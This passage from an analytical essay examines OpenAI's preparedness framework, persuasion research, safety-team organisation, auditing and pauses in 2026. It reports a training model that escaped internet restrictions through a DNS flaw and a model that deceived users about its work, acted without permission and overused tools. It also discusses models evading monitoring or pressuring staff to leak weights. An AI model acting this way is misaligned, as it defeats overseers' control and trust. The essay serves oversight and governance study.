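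Most of this effect didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. GPT-4o's effect had faded more slowly in the 2025 experiments, which covered a shorter period, with 36–42% remaining after a month.

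None of these experiments recorded votes, either. Voters hear from both sides, may feel loyal to a party and have to turn out to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, so a model that is good at changing opinions may not be good at changing votes.

A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. Suppose a campaign reaches 50 million people and changes the vote of one in every hundred, or 500,000 people. If they all switch from one candidate to the same rival, the gap between the two changes by a million votes, which would be enough to decide many national elections.

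This result depends on the effect lasting until polling day. If it shrank to about a seventh of its original size, as the effect on opinions did in the follow-up, the campaign would have moved only about 70,000 people. A rival campaign with an equally good model might cancel out some of that effect.

Getting people's attention would also be hard. Fifty million conversations of 14 minutes, the median length in the opinion experiments, would take almost 12 million hours. A campaign would need about 7,300 full-time canvassers for a year to hold them, while AI could hold them cheaply. But voters would have to give up the same amount of time. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and paying 50 million people at that rate would cost £140 million.

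The owner of a popular chatbot already has this attention, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, some of them to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A rule against customers campaigning with a chatbot doesn't restrict the company that owns it.

### Which criterion decides the matter?

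The three threat models do differently on the five criteria that OpenAI uses to choose its Tracked Categories.

| Criterion | Influence at scale | Pressure on one key person | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes for changing votes, less clearly for causing deaths | Yes, if the person controls something dangerous | Yes for harm to individual users |
| Measurable | Opinions are, election results hardly | Poorly, since a realistic test would be unethical | Poorly, since it develops over months |
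| Severe | Only if the political result leads to deaths or huge losses | Possibly | Only when many cases are added together |
| Net new | Yes in cost | Only if models outdo skilled human manipulators | Partly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not | Often | Not for the total harm, if the company acts on early cases |

OpenAI based its decision on severity. A stolen election might not kill anyone or destroy property, so on its own it doesn't meet the 2025 definition. It could lead to a war, but a persuasion test would provide very little evidence of how likely that was. The 2026 definition is looser because the deaths and losses it lists are only examples, so damage to democracy could also count.

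Even if OpenAI changed its definition of severity to include a stolen election, the case for treating influence at scale as a preparedness risk would still depend mostly on whether people could reverse the effects. Journalists can expose an influence campaign, courts can order a new vote, and voters can remove a government at the next election. A company can reasonably rely on monitoring and rules for customers if these remedies work, but it has to prevent the harm in advance if persuasion can stop people from using them.

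The answer is different for pressure on one key person. An engineer pressured into leaking a model's weights may regret it the next day, but nobody can get every copy back. OpenAI's research on long-range autonomy covers part of this threat, but it is unclear whether it covers a criminal who directs a model to pressure an official.

### Was OpenAI right to remove it?

thezvi also thinks that reversibility was the deciding issue, and he accepts that a company can leave out harms that people are able to deal with once they start. His objection is that persuasion might not be one of them, because people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the result. A model at the old Critical level could presumably convince people that it wasn't at that level. He also doubts that society could defend itself against such a model even with advance warning.

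The follow-up results support OpenAI's position for a single conversation with a stranger. They are much weaker evidence about a model that talks to the same person every day, since it could renew the effect before it faded. None of the experiments came close to showing that a model can make almost anyone act against their own interests. thezvi's objection is therefore a forecast about stronger models, but preparedness work exists largely to test such forecasts before they come true.

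Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than weapons or cyberattacks, so it is reasonable to address it through rules for customers.

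Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. Her concern is now more than theoretical, because models that beat debate champions in text are well past the old Medium level, which required only the persuasiveness of a typical person. It is harder to say whether they have reached High, because no experiment compares a chatbot with a "country-wide change agent". If OpenAI had kept the category and its 2023 rules, it would have had to answer that question before releasing such models. This doesn't show that the company removed persuasion to avoid the question, since the difficulty of measuring persuasion was a real reason to doubt the category.

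OpenAI's preferred remedies also have limits. In arguing for a response from society, OpenAI pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws for showing where AI-generated content comes from. But in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Monitoring can catch an influence operation, but maybe only after the vote. Still, society needs its own defences whatever OpenAI does, because better safeguards at the company would not stop someone from training a small open model to persuade.

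OpenAI had a reasonable case for no longer tracking persuasion, because nobody could connect a score on a persuasion test to a particular chance of severe harm. Its case for leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories was weaker, because those categories exist for risks that need better threat models and measurements. OpenAI kept nuclear weapons there even though it can't fully study them, and persuasion is much easier to study. The most useful next experiments would follow people who talk to the same model for months, or measure decisions that cost participants far more than £1.

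## Why give this work to a separate, permanent team?

Someone has to run an experiment that follows chatbot users for months, even though no product launch depends on the result. A company could ask its product-safety staff to do it, pay outsiders, or set up a permanent team for such work. OpenAI chose a permanent team in 2023 and also asked it to collect recommendations from other teams, such as Security and Policy Research.

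There are five main reasons to have a separate, permanent team. The work needs rare experts and takes longer than a product launch. People rewarded for launches shouldn't be the only judges of whether to launch. The risks affect one another, so someone has to look at them together. Someone also has to look for risks that no product team is responsible for.

Instead of creating a separate, permanent team, a company could try to meet these needs by placing specialists in its product and research teams, giving a central reviewer a veto over releases, or relying on outside evaluators and regulators.

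### Rare experts and slow projects

Few people understand both virology and language models. A company with ten product teams would struggle to hire one for each team, and probably wouldn't need to. If each team needed such a person for five weeks a year, one person could serve all ten.

Some of the work also depends on relationships with governments. For example, OpenAI plans to consult US officials on nuclear risks. To share secrets, those officials need a lasting contact with the right security clearance.

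This is a good argument for pooling specialists, but a weaker one for making them a separate team, since they could work in a research department and help other teams. Government bodies such as AISI have experts too, but a company would still need staff who could understand a warning from AISI and work out what to change.

A stronger reason is that preparedness work can take longer than the time between model releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices took four people more than a year, which is long enough for three releases. A manager preparing a release would be tempted to borrow those four people, which would delay the trial each time. Borrowing them is harder if they have their own budget and a boss who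 isn't responsible for the launch.

A permanent team also makes record-keeping easier. Uplift in biology is measured against the tools available in 2021, so somebody has to preserve old tests and results for as long as OpenAI uses that baseline.

A separate team does risk falling behind on how the models are changing. Specialists who work beside the developers see new abilities first, while a separate team could spend a year on a question that a new training method has made irrelevant.

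### Judging a product you want to release

Suppose a model's biology test gives an unclear result a week before release. The model may be dangerous, or the test may have been faulty. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch will find the second explanation easier to believe.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and may play down worrying results without realising it. The same pressure affects safety frameworks, because a pause in development costs so much that the people involved have a strong incentive to decide their safeguards are good enough.

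A second reviewer helps only if they form their own opinion. Suppose each of two reviewers would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the second reviewer accepts the first one's conclusion, the figure stays at 20%. A separate team may therefore add little protection if it sees only the results the developers choose to share.

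Specialists inside a research team usually report to someone who wants to finish the model, which is the arrangement's main weakness. Its main strength is that a research leader who takes safety seriously can stop the work directly. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff whose training runs didn't yet meet the company's new requirements could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there". A separate team without authority over research would have had to persuade someone like her to stop the runs.

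OpenAI has moved towards putting one executive in charge of both research and safety. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that this executive would take over the head of safety's role. Such an executive can plan safeguards from the start of a project, but has to argue both sides when safety and speed conflict.

### Risks that fall between specialists

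OpenAI warned in 2025 about models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. Such a model might get around the monitoring that OpenAI uses to track every other risk, which is a good argument for looking at risks together.

Suppose three specialists assess such a model. The cyber specialist reports that it can break out of a test environment, and the autonomy specialist reports that it can work unsupervised for days. The biology specialist concludes that the model is safe to use because monitoring would catch any dangerous work. But the biology specialist may never read the cyber report, and so may not realize that the model could switch off the monitoring.

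OpenAI's 2025 framework has eight Tracked and Research Categories, which make 28 possible pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter much, but someone has to find out which ones do.

A shared boss could keep track of how risks interact without a separate team. In August 2026 OpenAI told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin had written that no single team saw the whole picture once the work was split by subject. Jain could still see it herself if her subject leaders looked for interactions and she had time to compare their findings. OpenAI didn't mention a leader for long-range autonomy in its statement, though that is one of the two capabilities it warned about in combination in 2025.

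Other risks may not belong to any existing specialist. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how such gaps arise. Sometimes nobody is responsible for a risk, or the person responsible lacks the time or knowledge to manage it. Sometimes two teams each assume the other is dealing with it. For example, if a model pressured an employee into leaking its weights, the security team might treat this as a problem with the model's behaviour, and the product-safety team might treat it as a problem with office security.

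A permanent team is also well suited to the search for "unknown unknowns" that Mądry promised in 2023, because product staff have little reason to look for dangers that aren't flaws in their product. Outsiders may be better at questioning assumptions everyone in the company shares, but they can't investigate an internal use of a model if nobody has told them about it.

### How the alternatives compare

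| What the work needs | Specialists inside other teams | Central reviewer with a veto | Outside evaluators or regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare expertise and government contacts | Possible, but spread thinly | Still needs experts to run the tests | Strong, especially in government laboratories |
| Long projects | Vulnerable to launch deadlines | Little help if the review comes at the end | Possible if access lasts |
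| Judges who don't gain from a launch | Weak | Strong if management can't remove the reviewer | Strong unless the company chooses and pays them |
| A view of interacting risks | Weak unless someone combines the findings | Good, but limited to what the reports contain | Limited by access |
| A search for risks nobody owns | Weak | Weak, since reviewers mostly react to proposals | Good for new ideas, poor for internal use |

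Giving reviewers a veto over releases keeps managers from ignoring their advice, but a veto comes too late to prepare safeguards. If monitoring takes a year to build, blocking a release can delay the danger but can't produce the monitoring. Reviewers could also become too cautious, because they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product. Such caution might be acceptable when it might prevent a pandemic, but less so when it leads to a filter that keeps biologists from doing their work.

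Outside evaluators have a different weakness, because the company usually decides what they may see. Gomez and colleagues find that most outside checks are narrow and technical, such as METR's and Irregular's capability tests and Apollo Research's studies of scheming and deception. They find little evidence that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and the internal use of models before release also gets little outside scrutiny.

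These checks can be optional, as OpenAI's promises show. In 2023 it said qualified independent parties would audit its risk scores. Under its 2025 framework, outsiders test a release if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new wording is weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

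A regulator could demand access, but it would still need people inside the company to run slow studies and build safeguards before the law required them. The strongest case is therefore for a standing team to do the work and for outsiders to judge whether the company has done it well.

### Advising, deciding and auditing

A team can run every test and still have no authority over the release. Advisers recommend what to do, decision-makers accept or reject the advice and are responsible for the result, and auditors check whether the whole process works, including whether the advisers had good evidence.

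OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group mainly advises leadership, which makes the final decisions about releases. But the group itself decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

OpenAI also asks the group to oversee how well the company designs and follows the framework, a task that resembles auditing. But the group approves the threat models and makes the recommendations, so it would sometimes be checking its own work. Leadership also appoints the group's members, whereas auditors should be independent of the managers whose work they examine.

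The group's role may have become smaller since 2025. Under the 2025 framework, every covered model's Capabilities Report goes to the group. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Taken literally, this means some determinations can go ahead without the group's review. But the wording comes from a general summary, so it may not reflect a change in the rules.

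Many large companies separate these jobs using a system called the three lines of defence. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product, and who remain responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists who help them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which reports directly to the board of directors. In an AI company, researchers and product managers would be in the first line, and a preparedness team would be in the second. The Safety Advisory Group also fits best in the second line, because it answers to management.

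Internal audit matters because most board members work part-time and depend on executives for information. If a risk officer told the board that a model was unlikely to help a terrorist, an internal auditor would tell the board whether the tests behind that statement were any good. Schuett proposes that auditors sit in on discussions of test results, check compliance with the safety framework and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He found no public evidence of a frontier developer with such a function, although large technology companies generally have internal auditors for other purposes.

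An audit team would have to work quickly. With one major model released every 110 days, an annual audit would arrive after about three releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Those about who can approve a release, or who hears about a serious alert, stay useful for longer and cost less to obtain. They also discuss a mixed team, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. This would limit how many outsiders saw sensitive information, though it might look less independent than hiring an outside firm for everything.

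Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must already make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate. They can choose how to organise this, so the code doesn't guarantee an independent auditor.

The evidence for three lines of defence is thin. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisations used the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. However, the study was small and measured managers' perceptions rather than the number of accidents.

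### Lessons from NASA and the banks

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had grown used to it. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

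The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. In August 2003 it called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

The NASA case is a good precedent for keeping safety judgements away from people with a launch date to meet. It also goes well beyond OpenAI's arrangement, because NASA's independent authority was meant to decide on exceptions as well as give advice. But NASA engineers had detailed requirements for a machine that had flown more than 100 times. An AI company has no comparable standard for how much laboratory help a model may safely give, so an independent authority there would have to rely more on judgement.

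Separating roles at NASA did not ensure that safety officials' advice was followed. In 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because of the danger foam still posed. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Discovery returned safely, but one safe flight doesn't show who judged the risk correctly.

Banking also shows the danger of relying on job titles. Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer and formal limits on risk, yet its executives exceeded or raised those limits as they bet more on property. The bank collapsed in September 2008. In response to the wider crisis, regulators paid more attention to risk officers and, as Schuett recounts, recommended three lines of defence.

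A risk officer's standing within a bank may have mattered more than whether the bank had one. The finance researchers Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared American banks using measures such as the risk officer's pay and seniority. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis took less extreme risks and had fewer bad loans during it. The risk officers may not have caused the difference, since cautious banks may be more likely to hire powerful ones.

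The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A bank's risk officer protects the bank's own money, so shareholders have a reason to listen. An AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic that its model helped cause. It therefore has less reason to listen to its risk staff, which strengthens the case for outside supervision.

### Responsibility, independence and publicity

A separate team could make everyone else less careful, because engineers who think safety is another department's job may stop looking for problems themselves. Schuett quotes critics of the three lines of defence model making the same complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". For this reason, he advises large technology companies to expand their existing risk teams instead of creating new ones for AI. He is more open to a new team at a smaller laboratory that has no risk department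 to expand.

A company can reduce this danger by keeping product and research leaders responsible for their own safeguards. The separate team would test those safeguards, and a leader whose safeguards failed would have to explain why. For this to work, leaders' pay and promotion would have to depend on the test results.

Managers could also listen to the team and do nothing. Written recommendations make this harder, especially if other people can read them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, although the company may withhold sensitive parts. An employee who sees that leadership rejected a warning can at least raise a concern.

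Leaders' power to overrule the advisory group is a harder problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that the company will do whatever its leaders want, and doubts that the group or the board would object and prevail. If so, the group is not independent when it disagrees with the chief executive.

Such a team can still produce evidence that would otherwise not exist, and a chief executive who overrules its written warning takes a personal risk. These are reasons to have advisers, but a company shouldn't present them as an independent check. To be independent, the team would need a direct line to the board, a budget that executives couldn't cut, and protection from dismissal by the people it criticises. Schuett warns that even then, senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. He therefore recommends outside auditors as well, and eventually regulation,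 so that developers aren't left to assess their own work.

A sceptic might say that companies create these teams mainly for publicity. Schuett himself tells developers that the first one to set up an internal audit function would probably get most of the public-relations benefit. He also mentions a concern that being seen to have an outside audit can matter more to an organisation's reputation than what the auditors do.

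A team created for publicity could still do good work, so how a company responds to the team's objections is more informative than why it created the team. Outsiders could ask how often the team recommended a delay and how often leadership agreed. If the company never publishes a disagreement, outsiders can't tell whether the team persuades leadership, is afraid to object, or is ignored.

### When a rival releases first

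Commercial pressure may be greatest when a competitor releases a powerful model with weak safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI adopted a framework that allows it to lower its own requirements in response. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the company's earlier position that it would not release any model above "medium" risk, and reported that experts disagreed about the framework.

Once OpenAI has confirmed the rival's release, it can make the change only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and shares information showing that its safeguards remain stricter than the rival's.

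The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's filters may stop legitimate biologists without stopping the terrorist. This holds only if the two models are close substitutes. If OpenAI's model were easier to use or better at troubleshooting, lowering its safeguards would still help people who had failed with the rival's.

The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer. Suppose a rival's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster on its own, and OpenAI's safeguards reduce the chance for its own model from 1% to 0.1%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a disaster is about 1.1%. If OpenAI drops its safeguards, that rises to about 2%. The condition on overall risk should rule out the change here, but only if the people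 applying it distinguish misuse from misalignment.

OpenAI describes the requirement to stay stricter than the rival as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. On its own, the requirement sets a low minimum, because even a weak filter would meet it if the careless rival had no safeguards. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition on overall risk, which depends on OpenAI's own estimate.

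The reviewer of the 2025 framework partly welcomes the clause. They don't trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rivals, but they think promising to announce the change and share evidence is better than lowering standards quietly. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions through the Safety Advisory Group, which considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that assessment, so a rival's release could make the group more willing to accept OpenAI's safeguards without a formal change to the requirements, and hence without an announcement.

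The chief executive can use the clause based on the company's own assessment, at a time when a competitor is already winning customers. A better rule would require someone with no stake in the launch to confirm beforehand that the rival's model is comparable and that the added risk is small. An outside evaluator or an internal auditor who reports to the board could do this. OpenAI could add this requirement in the rewrite it announced in August 2026, if it keeps the clause.

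## What has happened to these teams in practice?

MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes the three safety teams OpenAI had that year: Safety Systems for existing products, Preparedness for frontier models and Superalignment for future superintelligent models. By late 2026, Safety Systems, the team closest to the products, was the only one that everyone agreed still existed.

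### Closures, departures and a reorganisation

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said publicly that OpenAI's safety culture had come second to "shiny products", according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Leike had seen how OpenAI set its priorities from the inside, but he was also speaking up for his own team.

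Adnkronos reports that OpenAI later closed two other teams, AGI Readiness and, in early 2026, Mission Alignment. These teams had different jobs, and some of their work may have continued elsewhere, so the number of closures is a poor guide to how much safety testing OpenAI does. It is better evidence that a team for long-term risks may not last long at OpenAI.

Preparedness lasted longer, but its leaders kept changing. In July 2024, nine months after announcing the team, OpenAI moved Mądry to a job focused on AI reasoning, CNBC reported. By April 2025 Johannes Heidecke was chief of preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. He had become head of Safety Systems in 2024, so he apparently ran both. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

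The Decoder also mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Heidecke said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, since an automated test can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But nobody can automate a study in which novices spend eight weeks learning to grow cells, so shorter reviews push a company towards the quickest evidence to collect.

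OpenAI reorganised its safety teams again in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays a Wired report that Heidecke was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who became head of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under her. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

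Wired reported the reorganisation on 10 July, more than a week before OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the reorganisation was not a response to the break-in. Mark Chen's argument for bringing safety staff into projects earlier is reasonable. But in the passage that PYMNTS quotes, he treats the faster pace as something safety staff must keep up with, and doesn't raise the possibility that they might need to slow it down.

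### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly saw the change as part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*). Scandinaro would stay and concentrate on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos.

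OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, who added the denial to her article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. OpenAI gave the same statement to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). When Constantin updated her article, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

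Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same newspaper, so their reports don't independently confirm it. The denial also has a single source, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the matter.

OpenAI and the newspaper's sources disagree about whether the team still exists, but they agree that OpenAI has divided responsibility by subject, since OpenAI's statement refers to separate research leaders who all report to Jain. Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI might call these people a team because they share a boss, while the newspaper's sources might say the team has gone because its members no longer share a budget, a plan and a leader dedicated to their work. Jain is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

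OpenAI could settle most of this by saying who now leads preparedness and how many people work on it full time, but its statement includes neither. Scandinaro's reported move slightly supports the newspaper's account, because the head of the whole programme would be taking charge of one part of it.

If OpenAI did disband the team, it probably didn't break a written promise. In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company said it would "establish a dedicated team to oversee technical work", as thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI left the team's separate role out of the 2025 version, more than a year before anyone reported that the team had been disbanded.

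### Which decisions followed tests, and which followed incidents?

The results of preparedness work are only useful if they affect what a company does, however it organises that work. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in 2026, for different reasons.

| Decision in 2026 | What came before it | Test or incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some Astra work (7 August) | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Mainly tests |
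| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face break-in and early test results on Astra | Both |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks (announced 31 August) | Its models had broken into real systems during evaluations | Incident |
| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model in training got around internet restrictions | Incident |
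| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | The model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and staying within its task | Tests |
| Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks (reported by 1 December) | Anthropic says safety incidents played no part | Unclear |

OpenAI's August pause covered training of the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security requirements took a lot of engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI said publicly that its new measures weren't only a response to the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but outsiders can't separate the effect of the break-in from that of the worrying results on Astra, which OpenAI got within three weeks of discovering it. Managers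 who have just seen a model attack another company are likely to take a bad test result more seriously.

September's pause clearly followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's settings for DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited access to the internet. InfoCom adds that the model reached a public chatbot. The length of the pause comes from IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's November account of its safety work.

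According to the same report, OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. This is useful once somebody has decided to stop a model, but a faster shutdown wouldn't have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue, or in July, when they didn't notice the attack until it was over.

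The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, more than a fifth of the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues give as the usual gap between major models. The delay was therefore not trivial, although neither pause stopped all of OpenAI's work.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which tests stopped a release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the decision not to release the model was separate from the previous week's training pause. The company hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions.

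However, OpenAI didn't shelve the model for crossing a threshold in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, so this wasn't a preparedness finding in the narrow sense. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that lies about its work is both dangerous and a bad product. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting, because it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier.

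Findings in the Tracked Categories have had a clearer effect on the terms of release, as with the biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent and the limits on Astra's hacking functions. But OpenAI does not appear to have withheld a finished model from all its customers solely because of such a finding.

In November 2026, OpenAI cited its paused training and GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of pacing its progress. It also said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. If OpenAI published how many models fail these reviews the first time, outsiders could tell whether the reviews are demanding.

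### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

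Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Later it delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, by six weeks for new frontier models.

So a company can pause without having promised to. But the old pledge would have mattered most in a harder case, where safeguards might take a year to build and a rival would use that year to get ahead. A pause of a few weeks doesn't show what Anthropic would do in that case. thezvi argued in September that Anthropic could hold back its next top models because Claude Opus 5.5 had put it clearly ahead. This is close to the reasoning in the new policy, and it means the public has less protection whenever the leading companies are level.

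OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, InfoCom reports. This is a fair argument for common rules. It also suggests that a preparedness team asking for a long delay would have to persuade its leaders to accept losing ground to a competitor, however good the team's evidence was. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, which might reduce the disadvantage of delaying if all three followed its standards.

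### Four outside assessors

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman made a similar promise in September 2026 and spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and a longer account by thezvi describe what each organisation will examine.

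| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
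| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data, which outsiders seldom can. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may tell readers so.

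Many safety researchers were still disappointed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an investigator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

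Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve both the individual assessors and the staff they meet. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support much of its criticism.

These limits became more worrying when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that the employees had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration. It isn't clear whether the dismissals were justified, but other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor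 anything OpenAI hasn't approved.

thezvi identifies a more basic gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR might find serious misbehaviour in a training run, but its report wouldn't necessarily show whether managers had already heard about it and carried on. The internal auditors that Schuett recommends would look for exactly that.

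OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The four assessments may well satisfy the accord but fall short of what Altman promised.

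### California's lawsuit

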